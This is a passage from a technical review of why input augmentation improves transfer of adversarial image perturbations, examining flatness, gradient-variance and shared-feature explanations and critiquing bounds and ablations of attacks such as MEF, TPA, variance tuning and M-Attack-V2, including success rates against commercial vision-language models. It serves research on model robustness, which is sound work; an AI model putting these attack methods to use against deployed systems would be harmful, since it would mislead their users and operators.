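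The neighbourhood is also wide. Long and colleagues sample noise of up to three times the perturbation budget, or 48 on the 0–255 scale. Noise of that size improves transfer, but it is well outside the range where we can trust a second-order approximation.

*Boosting Adversarial Transferability by Achieving Flat Local Maxima* (2023) introduced PGN and reports experimental evidence that adversarial examples at flat maxima transfer better. It lists the lack of a theoretical explanation as a limitation.

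Qiu and colleagues plotted the loss surface around adversarial images from nine attacks on ResNet-50, and the surface was flattest for their own attack, MEF. MEF also transferred better than PGN, by 4% with half the computation and by 8% with the same amount. However, each plot varies the image in only two random directions, in a space of more than 100,000 dimensions. The plots can easily miss a steep drop, and a victim's loss surface may differ from the surrogate's in a direction that isn't random.

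Qiu and colleagues also ran four flatness-seeking attacks for 100 steps on 100 images, with ResNet-50 as the surrogate and Inception-v3 as the victim. Once success had levelled off, the similarity between successive gradients was 0.10 to 0.25 for the attacks that pursued worst-case flatness and 0.38 to 0.88 for those that pursued average-case flatness. They take this to mean that worst-case attacks keep jumping between sharp spots, while average-case attacks settle on mediocre plateaus. MEF combines the two approaches by looking for the neighbouring region with the lowest average loss and raising the loss there. The plateau interpretation is a plausible guess, because the similarities only describe how the attacks move.

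Niu, Xie and colleagues (2025) also found a trade-off between height and flatness in *Enhancing Adversarial Transferability by Balancing Exploration and Exploitation with Gradient-Guided Sampling*. PGN made the loss surface flatter than plain random sampling did, but it also lowered the peak. They attribute the lower peak to the random samples, whose average gradient points only roughly towards the centre of a flat region. Their method chooses each sample in the direction of the previous sample's gradient, and their plots show a surface that is still flat but peaks higher than PGN's. If an image in a flatter region can transfer worse because its loss is too low, we cannot predict transfer from flatness alone.

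One result suggests that augmentation does more than flatten the loss. Adding input augmentation to MEF, which already finds flat regions, brought a further gain of 15% against defended models. If augmentation worked only by finding flat regions, it should have helped little here. But no attack reaches a perfectly flat region, so augmentation might have just flattened the loss further.

### Fan and colleagues' bound

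Fan and colleagues set out to test whether flatness guarantees transfer. They write the victim's loss as the surrogate's loss plus a difference, $D$, and look for an upper limit on $D$ at the adversarial image $x+\delta$. With $F$ as the surrogate's probability for the correct label, the bound is

$$\begin{aligned}\mathbb{E}\big[D(x+\delta)^2\big] \le\; & \mathbb{E}\big[D(x)^2 + C\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla D(x)\|^2\big] \\ & + (1+C)\,\mathbb{E}\big[\|\delta\|^2\|\nabla \log F(x+\delta)\|^2\big] \\ & + 2\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\|\delta\|^2 \sum_i \big|\nabla^2 \log F(x+\delta)_{ii}\big|\Big],\end{aligned}$$

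where $C$ is a constant no greater than 1.

The first line depends on how much the two models differ in loss and gradient on the original image. The attacker cannot change it by changing the perturbation's direction. Fan and colleagues expect it to be small if the models make similar predictions, and conclude that the surrogate doesn't need to share the victim's architecture or training data. That is optimistic, because two models can make similar predictions on an image and still have quite different gradients.

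The second line contains the slope of the surrogate's loss at the adversarial image, and the third contains the curvature of that loss. Fan and colleagues treat a small slope as flatness. An attack that reduces only the slope may leave the curvature high, so an image that is flat in their sense may still have a high bound.

They illustrate this with the function $\sin(x^2)$. Its peaks all have height 1, but they get narrower as $x$ increases. The second derivative is about −6.3 at the first peak and about −31.4 at the second. The slope is zero at both, so a penalty on the slope at a single point is the same for each peak.

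The example is correct, but it counts against only one definition of flatness. If the loss curves downwards along every pixel, the sum in the third line is the trace with its sign reversed, which is what averaging over noise penalises. Averaging would favour the first peak of $\sin(x^2)$. The dispute is therefore partly about terminology, because Long and colleagues use "flatness" for what Fan and colleagues treat as a separate obstacle to transfer. Long and colleagues even cite the bound as support for their position, because it includes a flatness term.

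The conclusion also doesn't follow from the bound, because a quantity can be low even when its upper bound is high. The bound shows only that, by this argument, a small slope is not enough to guarantee transfer, which is weaker than showing that flat images fail to transfer.

The bound is also loose at realistic settings. The theorem assumes a small $\|\delta\|^2$, but for a 224×224 image with pixel values scaled between 0 and 1, changing every value by the full budget of 16/255 gives a $\|\delta\|^2$ of about 590. The bound multiplies the squared slope and the curvature by this number. The theorem also assumes that the adversarial image always has a higher loss on the surrogate than on the victim, and that the surrogate is a ResNet-like network.

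Fan and colleagues turned the bound into an attack, TPA, which penalises the size of the gradient at random points around the image instead of only at the image. If the gradient is close to zero throughout a neighbourhood, the curvature must be low too. Fan and colleagues tested TPA on 10,000 ImageNet images and report that it was the first transfer attack to average 90% success against transformers. With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, momentum alone succeeded on 43.1% of images against one transformer (ViT) and 55.9% against another (Swin). TPA's success can't show that flatness is insufficient, because TPA seeks flatness over a wider area. Qiu and colleagues list it among the flatness-seeking attacks.

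### Flatness and the difference between models

A later bound makes the role of flatness explicit. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeking Flat Minima over Diverse Surrogates for Improved Adversarial Transferability*, treat victims and surrogates as draws from two different distributions of models. Their loss measures how badly the attack fails, so lower is better. Writing $R_T$ for the average loss on victims and $\hat R_S$ for the average on the attacker's $K$ surrogates, they prove that, with high probability,

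$$R_T(\hat x) \le \hat R_S(\hat x) + \Big[\max_{\|e\|_2 \le \rho} \hat R_S(\hat x + e) - \hat R_S(\hat x)\Big] + \tfrac{1}{c_1}D(P_T \| P_S) + c_2 r + \varepsilon_K.$$

The term in square brackets is sharpness, the most the attack can worsen if the image moves by up to $\rho$. $D$ is the discrepancy between the victim distribution $P_T$ and the surrogate distribution $P_S$. In the simplest version, $D$ is the largest gap in average loss between victims and surrogates over all images whose loss on the surrogates is at most $r$, and the term $c_2 r$ disappears. The constants $c_1$ and $c_2$ set the weight of each part, and $\varepsilon_K$ accounts for the risk that the available surrogates are unrepresentative.

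A perfectly flat adversarial image makes the sharpness term zero but leaves the discrepancy unchanged. Flatness therefore helps most when the victims resemble the surrogates, and guarantees little when they don't. This is consistent with Fan and colleagues' view that flatness alone cannot guarantee transfer, but it also gives a reason to seek flatness. The attacker can't calculate the discrepancy because the victims are unknown. Zheng and colleagues instead choose surrogates with diverse weaknesses and adapt RAP, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, to work across all the surrogates. Both changes improved transfer in their tests.

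This bound is no more useful as a numerical guarantee than the earlier ones. The term $\varepsilon_K$ grows with the number of pixel values and shrinks with the number of surrogates. For an image 224 pixels a side, with $\rho$ equal to the perturbation limit and the loss scaled to lie between 0 and 1, $\varepsilon_K$ stays above 1 until the attacker has about 26,000 surrogates. A larger $\rho$ reduces $\varepsilon_K$ but increases the sharpness term. Experiments on input augmentation usually use a single surrogate, in which case the formula divides by zero and gives no bound.

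Qiu and colleagues claim a stronger theorem, that increasing average-case flatness itself reduces the difference in loss between models. Flatness is a property of the surrogate's loss, so any such theorem has to assume something about the victim. Its usefulness therefore depends on how closely real victims satisfy that assumption, which can't be determined from the theorem.

### A flatness-seeking optimiser on image–caption models

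The evidence so far comes from classifiers. For contrastive encoders, the most direct test is an ablation of SimVLA, an image–caption attack from Ren and colleagues. SimVLA changes the image with the optimiser MIM-PGIA, which approximates RAP's search for the worst nearby image by stepping against the previous gradient. Ren and colleagues added MIM-PGIA to four attacks, including SGA and two that build on it, DRA and SA-AET, using ALBEF as the surrogate each time. The table gives the change in attack success rate, in percentage points, first for retrieving captions from images and then for retrieving images from captions.

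| Attack | CLIP with a transformer | CLIP with a convolutional network | TCL |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimVLA | +1.9 / +1.1 | +1.6 / +0.8 | +4.2 / +3.4 |
| SGA | +1.7 / +1.7 | +2.0 / +0.2 | +2.0 / +2.1 |
| DRA | −1.2 / +0.1 | +0.6 / +1.2 | +2.0 / +2.0 |
| SA-AET | +0.4 / −0.6 | +1.1 / +1.1 | +1.3 / +0.9 |

These changes are tiny compared with RAP's gains on classifiers, and two of them are losses. Caption retrieval used only 1,000 images, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. Many of the changes are no bigger than that, although the error in the difference between two attacks is somewhat smaller because they were compared on the same images.

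For SimVLA, the optimiser helped most on TCL. Like ALBEF, TCL processes image and text jointly, while CLIP encodes them separately. We would expect this from Zheng and colleagues' bound, which implies that flatness helps when the victim resembles the surrogate. The other three attacks show the pattern less clearly.

Flatness may still matter for encoders, even though MIM-PGIA brought only small gains. Most of the transfer in this setting comes from the changed caption, and the image attack took only ten steps, so a better image optimiser had little room to help. But even the small gains may come partly from momentum, which the previous optimiser lacked. The ablation compares only success rates, so we can't tell from it whether MIM-PGIA found flatter regions.

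### SSA-CWA

Another flatness-seeking attack, SSA-CWA, is even harder to interpret because its SSA part, a frequency-domain transformation, is already a form of input augmentation. The CWA part, from *Rethinking Model Ensemble in Transfer-based Adversarial Attacks*, follows from the quadratic approximation above and searches for an image where the surrogates' losses are flat and their optima are close together.

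*Scaling Laws for Black box Adversarial Attacks* (2024) compared several combinations and found that SSA-CWA had the highest success rate, ahead of a version that used CWA with momentum and no frequency transformation. Augmentation therefore improved an attack already designed to find flat regions, as it did with MEF. The paper also gives a different reason for using CWA, which is that it encourages the surrogates' gradients to point in similar directions. As the number of surrogates grows, their gradients increasingly conflict and can cancel until the attack stalls. CWA's success may be due as much to this alignment of gradients as to flatness.

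A poor result for SSA-CWA on a commercial vision-language model would therefore be weak evidence against flatness. If M-Attack did better on the same model, the reason could be its crops, its CLIP surrogates, or its loss, which compares the image with a target image. A fair test would keep the surrogates and loss the same and switch only the flatness-seeking step on and off.

### Crops are not small noise

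The derivation at the start of this section assumes that each view is the original image plus small random noise, independent in each pixel and zero on average, but no part of this assumption holds for a crop.

When M-Attack enlarges a centred crop that keeps half of the image's area, everything in it grows by a factor of about 1.4. A detail 50 pixels from the centre moves outward by about 21 pixels, more than the 16-pixel width of a typical transformer patch. When an edge between dark and light areas moves, individual pixel values can change by nearly the full range of 0 to 255. There is no reason to expect the second-order approximation to hold for changes this large.

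The changes don't average to zero either. The average of many crops is a blurred, enlarged version of the original picture, so the gradient term in the expansion no longer cancels. Neighbouring pixels also change together, so the effect on the loss depends on more than the Hessian's diagonal. Milder transformations have similar problems. Shifting a photograph by a few pixels can change the values along every sharp edge, and halving all the pixel values changes most of them substantially.

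Flatness can still be defined for crops, but it is a different property from flatness in pixel space. A crop has only a few parameters, such as position and size, and an image is flat under crops if its similarity to the target image stays high as they vary. Averaging over crops directly favors this property, since an image that matches the target only when whole will score badly. But it does not necessarily make the loss flat in pixel space. An image could match the target in every crop but stop matching after a small change to its pixels, or it could tolerate pixel noise but match in only a few crops.

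The results for SimVLA and SSA-CWA are only indirect evidence on this, because they are success rates and don't measure flatness under crops. One could measure flatness by taking finished M-Attack images, made with and without source-side crops, and recording how much their similarity to the target image on the surrogates varies under pixel noise and, separately, under new crops. If cropping reduced the variation under new crops but not under noise, the results for RAP and PGN would do little to explain why cropping improves transfer.

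## Explanation three: lower gradient variance

Randomly cropping an image changes the gradient, so two crops of the same image give the attacker different directions in which to move the pixels. Either may be far from the average direction over many crops. According to the third explanation, these differences are noise, and attacks transfer better when they average it out.

### Roughness and sampling noise

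Papers on transfer use "gradient variance" for at least two quantities. One is how much the surrogate's gradient $g(x)$ changes when the image $x$ changes slightly. If it changes a lot, the loss surface around $x$ is rough. This roughness is a fixed property of the network, so it affects even an attack with no random element.

The other quantity is the noise from sampling random views. An attack that draws a transformation $T$ gets a gradient $g_T$ that differs randomly from the mean over all transformations, $\mu = \mathbb{E}[g_T]$. Augmentation creates this noise, since a plain attack always gets the same gradient from the same image.

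Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Stochastic Variance Reduced Ensemble Adversarial Attack for Boosting the Adversarial Transferability*, use the term in yet another sense, for disagreement between surrogates. This kind of variance exists only when there is more than one surrogate. On a sample image, the update directions of different classifiers had very low cosine similarity. Their attack picks one surrogate at a time and corrects its gradient towards the ensemble average.

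### Smoothing a rough loss surface

Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding and Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, were concerned with roughness. They reasoned that accurate classifiers should have similar loss surfaces on a large scale, while each has its own small ripples. The gradient at a single point mostly follows the ripples, which the victim doesn't share. Their variance-reduced attack therefore averages the gradient over $m$ noisy copies of the image:

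$$G(x) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} \nabla L(x+\xi_i), \qquad \xi_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I),$$

and uses the sign of $G$ for each step.

To check that the averaged gradient suits other models better, they measured its cosine similarity with the victim's gradient on 5,000 images, for two pairs of classifiers. The similarity was higher than the plain gradient's and rose steadily with $m$. The rise with $m$ is almost guaranteed mathematically. Averaging leaves the expected inner product with the victim's gradient unchanged but shortens the surrogate's averaged gradient as the noise cancels, so the cosine increases whenever the inner product is positive. The advantage over the plain gradient is more informative because it isn't guaranteed.

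They also split the plain gradient of ResNet-34 on one image into its smoothed direction and the remainder. A small change to the image along either direction changed ResNet-34's prediction. A small change along the smoothed direction also changed DenseNet-121's prediction, but even a large change along the remainder did not.

Wu and colleagues used 100 gradients per image for both attacks, and few later papers keep this number equal. The plain attack took 100 small steps, while the variance-reduced attack took five larger steps with 20 noisy copies each. The table also includes results from another of their experiments, in which the plain attack took only five steps. Each experiment used its own random sample of images.

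| Surrogate and victim | Plain, 5 steps | Plain, 100 steps | Averaged, 5 steps of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121 to VGG-13 | 58.7% | 62.2% | 82.2% |
| VGG-13 to DenseNet-121 | 15.9% | 24.1% | 49.2% |

The gain from averaging is large. The plain attack did slightly better with 100 steps than with five, so overfitting to the surrogate during the extra steps doesn't explain the gain.

These results don't favour the third explanation over flatness. The flatness derivation began with the same smoothed loss, an average over random noise, so both explanations lead to the same attack. Wu and colleagues describe the method as a search for images that withstand Gaussian noise. They found that the resulting images also withstood rotation, blurring and JPEG compression better than images from the plain attack.

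The noise level $\sigma$ determines which loss the attack maximises. Transfer peaked at a moderate $\sigma$, about 15 on the 0–255 scale for ResNet-18 and 20 for DenseNet-161. The number of copies $m$ affects only how precisely the attack estimates the gradient of that loss, and more copies always improved transfer.

### Variance tuning

Wang and He (2021), in *Enhancing the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks through Variance Tuning*, define the gradient variance of an image as

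$$V(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla L(x')\big] - \nabla L(x),$$

where $x'$ ranges over images near $x$. Despite its name, this is a difference between two gradients, so it is a vector and has no square in it. The attack estimates it from 20 random neighbours and adds it to the gradient at the next step. Rearranging the sum shows what the update contains:

$$\nabla L(x_t) + V(x_{t-1}) = \mathbb{E}_{x'}\big[\nabla L(x')\big] + \big[\nabla L(x_t) - \nabla L(x_{t-1})\big],$$

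with $x'$ now near $x_{t-1}$. The first term is the neighbourhood average that Wu and colleagues used, taken one step late. The second is a correction for how the gradient has changed since then.

The idea comes from methods that speed up network training by reducing the noise that arises when each gradient is estimated from a random sample of the data. An attack on one surrogate has no such noise, because it differentiates the same network at every step. The only sampling noise in variance tuning comes from the 20 neighbours it samples, so the method, like Wu and colleagues', reduces the effect of roughness.

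With Inception-v3 as the surrogate, ε = 16 and ten steps, variance tuning raised the momentum attack's success on Inception-v4 from 43.6% to 71.7%. On an adversarially trained version of Inception-v3, success rose from 13.1% to 32.8%. However, variance tuning needs about 21 gradients per step instead of one, and the comparison didn't give the momentum attack extra computation to match. Using more than 20 neighbours improved success little further.

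Wang and He also added variance tuning to an attack that already combined resizing and padding, translation and scaling. Success on Inception-v4 rose from 85.4% to 88.6%, which eliminated about a fifth of the remaining failures. Tuning had eliminated half of the momentum attack's failures on the same victim. Augmentation may therefore already provide much of the smoothing for victims with ordinary training. The gain was still large on an adversarially trained Inception-ResNet-v2, where success rose from 45.2% to 64.7%.

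### When noise over views stops an attack

Some defences randomly transform every input before classifying it, so the attacker's main difficulty is the noise from sampling transformed copies. In *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses*, Sitawarin, Golan-Strieb and Wagner (2022) attacked such a defence with full knowledge of the network and the transformations. On a ten-class subset of ImageNet, the defended classifier classified 89% of unaltered images correctly. The standard attack, which averages gradients over random transformations as Athalye and colleagues did, reduced this to 71%, and their new attack reduced it to 6%.

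Sitawarin and colleagues attribute the difference to the variance of the gradients. Their attack changed both the loss function and the optimiser, and its advantage on the small images of CIFAR-10 was slight (30% accuracy against 34%). Still, the result suggests that gradient noise across views can prevent an attack from reaching its objective. These attackers had the victim's weights, so reaching the objective was enough. A transfer attack also needs an objective that works well for models it has never used.

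### Nearly orthogonal gradients in M-Attack

M-Attack's gradients are very noisy across views because each step uses a single random crop of the source image. Zhao and colleagues measured this noise and built a revised attack, M-Attack-V2, to reduce it.

With the target crop fixed, the gradients from two random source crops had a cosine similarity below 0.1 once the crops' shared area fell below 80% of the area they covered together. Between successive steps of M-Attack, where the source and target crops both change, the similarity stayed close to zero throughout the run. For M-Attack-V2 it was around 0.2. These figures are averages over 200 runs.

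Cosine similarities this low can still be meaningful. A 224 × 224 colour image has about 150,000 pixel values, and two random directions in a space of that size typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.003. A similarity of 0.02 would therefore indicate a real common component, even though it would look like zero on most plots.

Zhao and colleagues attribute the low similarity to how vision transformers process an image. The transformer divides the image into a fixed grid of patches and turns each patch into a vector, called a token. Shifting the image by a pixel or less changes the contents of every token. This alters the attention weights, through which each token draws information from the others, and so affects the gradient everywhere. The gradient is also concentrated in sharp spikes, so two similar patterns offset by a few pixels can barely overlap.

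In their gradient maps for the convolutional ResNet-50, by contrast, the pattern stays much the same between heavily overlapping crops. This fits the translation method's assumption that shifting an image mostly shifts its gradient. But they compare the ResNet-50 maps only visually, without reporting a similarity score, and the two kinds of network differ in more than the token grid. Wu and colleagues' smoothing helped a lot when ResNets were the surrogates, which implies that convolutional networks have rough gradients too.

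Random crops are also an indirect test of the grid, because they change the image's scale as well as its position. A more direct test would shift the image without rescaling it. If the grid is the cause, similarity should fall as the shift grows to half a patch and recover when it reaches a whole patch, because the tokens then have the same contents as before, in new positions.

### What averaging crops can remove

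M-Attack-V2 averages the gradients of $K$ source crops within each step, normally ten. Zhao and colleagues model the gradient from one crop as

$$g_T = \mu + \xi_T,$$

where $\mu$ is the mean over crops and $\xi_T$ is the residual peculiar to crop $T$. If $\sigma^2$ is the expected squared length of a residual, the variance over views of the averaged gradient satisfies

$$\mathrm{Var}\Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} g_k\Big) \le \frac{\sigma^2}{K} + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\bar\rho\,\sigma^2,$$

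where $\bar\rho$ is the average correlation between the residuals of two crops.

The term $\sigma^2/K$ shrinks as the attack adds crops. The other term is correlated noise, which no number of crops can average away. For example, if $\bar\rho$ is 0.1, the bound is $0.19\sigma^2$ for ten crops and $0.109\sigma^2$ for a hundred, and it never falls below $0.1\sigma^2$. Zhao and colleagues interpret this second term as the part that survives because the crops share a direction, and conclude that averaging preserves directions that many crops support. The conclusion is right, but it doesn't follow from this term, because the shared direction is $\mu$, and the definition of $\bar\rho$ subtracts $\mu$ from every gradient before comparing them. Averaging preserves $\mu$ because the average of $K$ copies of $\mu$ is $\mu$.

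The proof also replaces the expected product of the correlation and the residuals' lengths with a product of separate expectations. This step can fail if the correlation tends to be high when the residuals are long. Defining $\bar\rho$ as the expected inner product of two residuals divided by $\sigma^2$ fixes this and makes the bound an equality.

With that definition, independent crops have a $\bar\rho$ of zero as long as the target stays fixed, so the variance is $\sigma^2/K$. Zhao and colleagues describe their crops as independent on their project page. The target image can still introduce correlated noise, because all the source crops in a step share the same randomly transformed targets. An unlucky draw pushes all ten gradients in the same wrong direction, and adding more source crops can't correct that. This is a good reason for M-Attack-V2 to transform the target image more gently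 than M-Attack does.

The model also predicts how similar successive gradients should be. Take two independent averages of $K$ crops each. Their expected inner product is $\|\mu\|^2$, and each has an expected squared length of $\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2/K$. If $c_1$ is the typical cosine between two single-crop gradients, the cosine between the averages is approximately

$$c_K = \frac{\|\mu\|^2}{\|\mu\|^2 + \sigma^2/K} = \frac{K c_1}{1 + (K-1)c_1}.$$

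Suppose $c_1$ is 0.02, which is compatible with M-Attack's near-zero similarity. Then $c_{10}$ is 0.2/1.18, or about 0.17, close to the 0.2 measured for the full M-Attack-V2. Averaging ten crops could therefore produce nearly all of the increase by itself, although the gentler targets probably contributed too. At this $c_1$, the noise in a single-crop gradient is seven times as long as $\mu$. The cosine between the attack's direction and $\mu$ rises from about 0.14 with one crop to 0.41 with ten, and would reach 0.82 with a hundred.

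The theorem concerns only how well the attack estimates the surrogates' mean gradient. The victim's loss may or may not rise in that direction.

### Momentum and the ablation

M-Attack-V2 also averages gradients over time. Its momentum term keeps 90% of the previous running average at each step and adds 10% of the new gradient. If $\mu$ changes slowly, a running average with these weights has the same noise as a plain average of 19 gradients, without computing any extra gradients. Zhao and colleagues describe this as replaying the gradients of earlier crops. The optimiser, Adam, also divides each pixel's update by the typical size of its recent gradients, which keeps a few spikes from dominating.

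In the main comparison, on 100 pairs of images, M-Attack-V2 scored 60% on GPT-6 Astra and 61% on GPT-6.1 Sol, compared with 40% for M-Attack. In a larger test on 1,000 pairs, M-Attack-V2 scored 53% to M-Attack's 28% on GPT-6 Astra, and 52% to 26% on GPT-6.1 Sol. The improvement is therefore not due to a small sample, but it reflects several changes made together, including a different set of encoders.

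To separate these changes, Zhao and colleagues removed components one or two at a time while keeping the new encoders. The table gives ASR and, in brackets, the share of images for which at least half of the target's keywords matched.

| Version | GPT-6 Luna | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 58% (36%) | 68% (56%) |
| One crop per step | 44% (30%) | 57% (39%) |
| One crop, no auxiliary target images | 32% (22%) | 49% (43%) |
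| No momentum | 46% (28%) | 70% (58%) |

Going back to one crop per step lowered results by 14 points on GPT-6 Luna and 11 on GPT-6 Astra. The one-crop version still uses momentum, so it averages over about 19 recent crops, compared with about 190 for the full method. The clear drop suggests that gradient noise still hurt transfer after momentum had reduced it.

The differences are not much larger than the uncertainty, though. With 100 images, the standard error of a difference between two such rates is about 7 points, or somewhat less because the versions share the same images. The full method's rates also vary between experiments. It gets 76% on GPT-6 Luna and 60% on GPT-6 Astra in the main results, but 58% and 68% in the ablation, and the paper lists no difference in settings. The 18-point gap on GPT-6 Luna is larger than the effect of removing multi-crop averaging.

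The evidence on momentum is mixed. Removing it lowered success by 12 points on GPT-6 Luna but raised it by two on GPT-6 Astra. In a separate test on older models, adding momentum to a sign-based version of M-Attack-V2 raised success on Claude 3.7 from 46% to 57%, but lowered it slightly on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5. If gradient noise across views were the main obstacle, we would expect momentum to help more consistently, unless ten crops had already removed most of the harmful noise.

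Varying the number of crops tests the explanation more directly, because it leaves the distribution of crops, and therefore $\mu$, unchanged. Increasing the number from five to 40 raised success from 62% to 70% on GPT-6 Astra and from 60% to 70% on GPT-6.1 Sol. Success on GPT-6 Luna varied between 58% and 80% with no consistent trend, and success on two other victim models was already above 90% at every setting. More crops probably do help, as both Wu and colleagues and Wang and He found for noisy copies, but an eightfold increase in computation raised success by ten points at most.

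### Whether the comparison is fair on compute

Ten crops per step require ten times as many source gradients. By Zhao and colleagues' formula, which also counts the processing of target images, a step of M-Attack-V2 at its normal settings takes about 17 times as much computation as a step of M-Attack with the same encoders. They timed M-Attack-V2 at 24.1 seconds per image, against 22.0 for M-Attack, but with two crops per step instead of ten. A graphics card can process a few crops together in little more time than one. With two crops and its other components in place, M-Attack-V2 beat M-Attack by 13 points on Claude 3.7 and six on GPT-4o.

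The comparison of step counts comes closest to equal computation. M-Attack-V2 with 100 steps did better than M-Attack with 500 on every victim model tested. But M-Attack-V2 still used 1,000 crop gradients to M-Attack's 500, and the two attacks also used different encoders and targets.

Wu and colleagues' test gave each attack 100 gradients, but it doesn't settle the question either. It compared noisy copies with the unaltered image, so the two attacks were maximising different losses. Comparing 300 steps of ten crops with 3,000 steps of one crop, each step a tenth as large, would isolate the effect of noise over views if the encoders, targets and optimiser were the same. If the two transferred equally well, averaging within a step would be just one way to use the computation.

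### How a single noisy crop can still work

M-Attack often succeeds even though its successive gradients are almost orthogonal, and a rough calculation shows how. Suppose that the noise is normally distributed and that the mean gradient in every pixel is one-seventh of the noise's standard deviation, which is the ratio that the cosine of 0.02 implies on average. The sign of a single-crop gradient is then right about 56% of the time. Over 300 steps of one unit each, a pixel would move an expected net 34 units in the right direction, with a standard deviation of 17 from the noise. The perturbation budget is only 16 units, so most pixels can reach it within 300 steps.

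With steps of a quarter of a unit, the expected movement is only 8.5, about half the budget. M-Attack does perform worse with small steps. On Gemini 3.8 Flash, its success rate was 46% with quarter-unit steps and 86–87% with steps of one unit or slightly more, while M-Attack-V2 stayed at 90% or above. Real gradients are spikier than this calculation assumes, but it suggests that noise over views mainly slows the attack down. That slowdown may also explain why M-Attack-V2's perturbations are about a quarter larger on average within the same budget. The larger perturbations could account for some of M-Attack-V2's advantage, although SSA-CWA makes much larger ones still and rarely succeeds on these victim models.

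### Why cropping helps in the first place

In Li and colleagues' comparison, M-Attack transferred worst when it cropped neither image, even though its gradients then had no sampling noise. Drawing one random source crop per step adds a great deal of noise from the choice of view, and success rose sharply. Averaging ten crops removes most of that noise, and success rose again. Cropping helps even though it makes the gradient noisier, so lower noise across views cannot be the reason it helps. The same is true of resizing and padding with a single view per step.

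These results make sense if we separate two effects of an augmented attack. Replacing the whole image with random crops changes $\mu$, the direction that the attack follows on average. Averaging more crops gives a better estimate of $\mu$ without changing it. Lower gradient variance explains only the improvement from averaging more crops.

A defender could reply that the whole-image gradient is noisy in the other sense, because it follows ripples in the surrogate's loss surface. Random crops would smooth these out over many steps, while adding some sampling noise. But then the benefit comes from a smoother objective, which is the flatness explanation again, with the same problem that a crop changes the image far too much to count as a small disturbance. Other random transformations should also smooth the surface, which is hard to reconcile with the poor results of colour jitter. So the mean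 gradient over crops must have some property, beyond being an average, that makes it work better against other models than the mean gradient over recoloured copies does.

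## Explanation four: features the models share

According to the fourth explanation, the average gradient over crops transfers better because it favours features that many models share, and so is closer to those models' gradients.

### Gradient alignment

Let $g_s$ and $g_v$ be the gradients of the surrogate's and the victim's loss at the image $x$. For a small perturbation $\delta$,

$$L_v(x+\delta) \approx L_v(x) + g_v^\top \delta.$$

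If the attacker takes a step of length $\lambda$ along the surrogate's gradient, then $\delta = \lambda g_s / \|g_s\|$, and the victim's loss rises by

$$\lambda\,\|g_v\|\cos(g_s, g_v).$$

An attacker with the victim's weights could step along $g_v$ and raise the victim's loss by $\lambda\|g_v\|$. The cosine, called gradient alignment, is therefore the fraction of that increase that a transfer attack achieves. At an alignment of 0.14, a transfer attack needs a step about seven times as long to achieve the same increase, if the victim's loss stays linear that far.

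Most of the attacks covered so far use the sign of the gradient. For these, the fraction is the share of the victim's gradient, by size, on pixels where the two signs agree, minus the share on pixels where they disagree. If the signs agree on 57% of the gradient, the fraction is 0.57 − 0.43 = 0.14, so a small majority of correct signs is enough for some transfer.

The best-known study of alignment is *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* by Demontis and colleagues (2019). According to Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2023) in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?*, it found that transfer correlates positively with alignment and negatively with the complexity of the surrogate. A complex surrogate has a loss surface with many local optima. Complexity matters because attacks take many steps, and two gradients that agree at the original image may soon diverge if either model's loss surface is rough.

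### Alignment and smoothness together

Zhang and colleagues combine the two factors in a lower bound on the probability that an adversarial image fools both models. In simplified form, the bound is

$$\Pr(\text{both fooled}) \ge C - k\sqrt{1 - S},$$

where $S$ is the lowest alignment between the two models on any image from the data distribution. $C$ is larger when the surrogate is smoother, meaning that its loss curves less sharply around ordinary images. (The flatness explanation concerned the loss around the finished adversarial image, and two attacks on the same surrogate can differ in that.)

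For an attack that nearly always fools the surrogate, $k$ is about 1.4 under the paper's simplifying assumptions. $C$ is the guarantee for perfectly aligned gradients and can't usefully exceed 1, so the bound is positive only if $S$ is above 0.5. The researchers measured an average alignment of 0.141 between a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, both trained on CIFAR-10. The bound therefore shows the direction of each factor's effect but doesn't guarantee any transfer between these two networks.

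Their measurements are more informative. They trained surrogates in many different ways, on CIFAR-10 and on ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, and correlated the properties of each surrogate with its success on victims. With ResNet-50 as the victim on CIFAR-10 and a perturbation budget (ε) of 4, the correlation with success was 0.91 for alignment and 0.54 for smoothness. At an ε of 16, both were about 0.76. It makes sense that alignment predicts success less well at the larger budget, because the image moves further from the point where the researchers measured alignment. On ImageNette, alignment was the better predictor at every budget, with correlations of 0.72 to 0.86, against 0.41 to 0.63 for smoothness. Together the two factors accounted for 69% to 92% of the variation in success, depending on the victim and the budget.

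The two factors can also conflict. Adversarial training, which adds adversarial images to the training set, makes a network smoother but lowers its alignment with ordinarily trained victims. Training with weak perturbations quickly improves smoothness and reduces alignment only slightly, so the network becomes a better surrogate. When the perturbations are strong, smoothness has almost stopped improving while alignment keeps falling, and the network becomes a worse surrogate. This trade-off is the paper's answer to the question in its title.

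### Augmenting the surrogate's training

Zhang and colleagues also tested data augmentation, but they applied it while training the surrogate. This changes the surrogate's weights, and therefore what it responds to, whereas transforming the image during an attack does not change the weights.

The study tested four training methods. Mixup blends two training images and their labels, and CutMix pastes part of one image into another and mixes the labels. Cutout masks a random region of the image. Label smoothing leaves the image unchanged but moves some of the label's probability to other classes. The table gives attack success rates on ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10 surrogates at an ε of 8. A surrogate trained without augmentation reached 79.9%.

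| Augmentation in training | Weakest setting | Strongest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Mixup | 57.1% | 31.3% |
| CutMix | 46.4% | 19.5% |
| Cutout | 78.7% | 63.9% |
| Label smoothing | 47.5% | 50.7% |

Alignment fell most with the three methods that change the labels. Cutout lowered it slightly on CIFAR-10 and hardly at all on ImageNette. The researchers attribute these drops to training data. A surrogate trained on blended images learns from a different distribution than a victim trained on ordinary photographs, so their gradients diverge.

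Augmentation can harm transfer when used in training and still help it when used in an attack. Training on blended images can give the surrogate features that other models lack, whereas transforming the attacked image can only select among features the surrogate already has. The transformations also differ, since none of the four used in training resizes or shifts the image.

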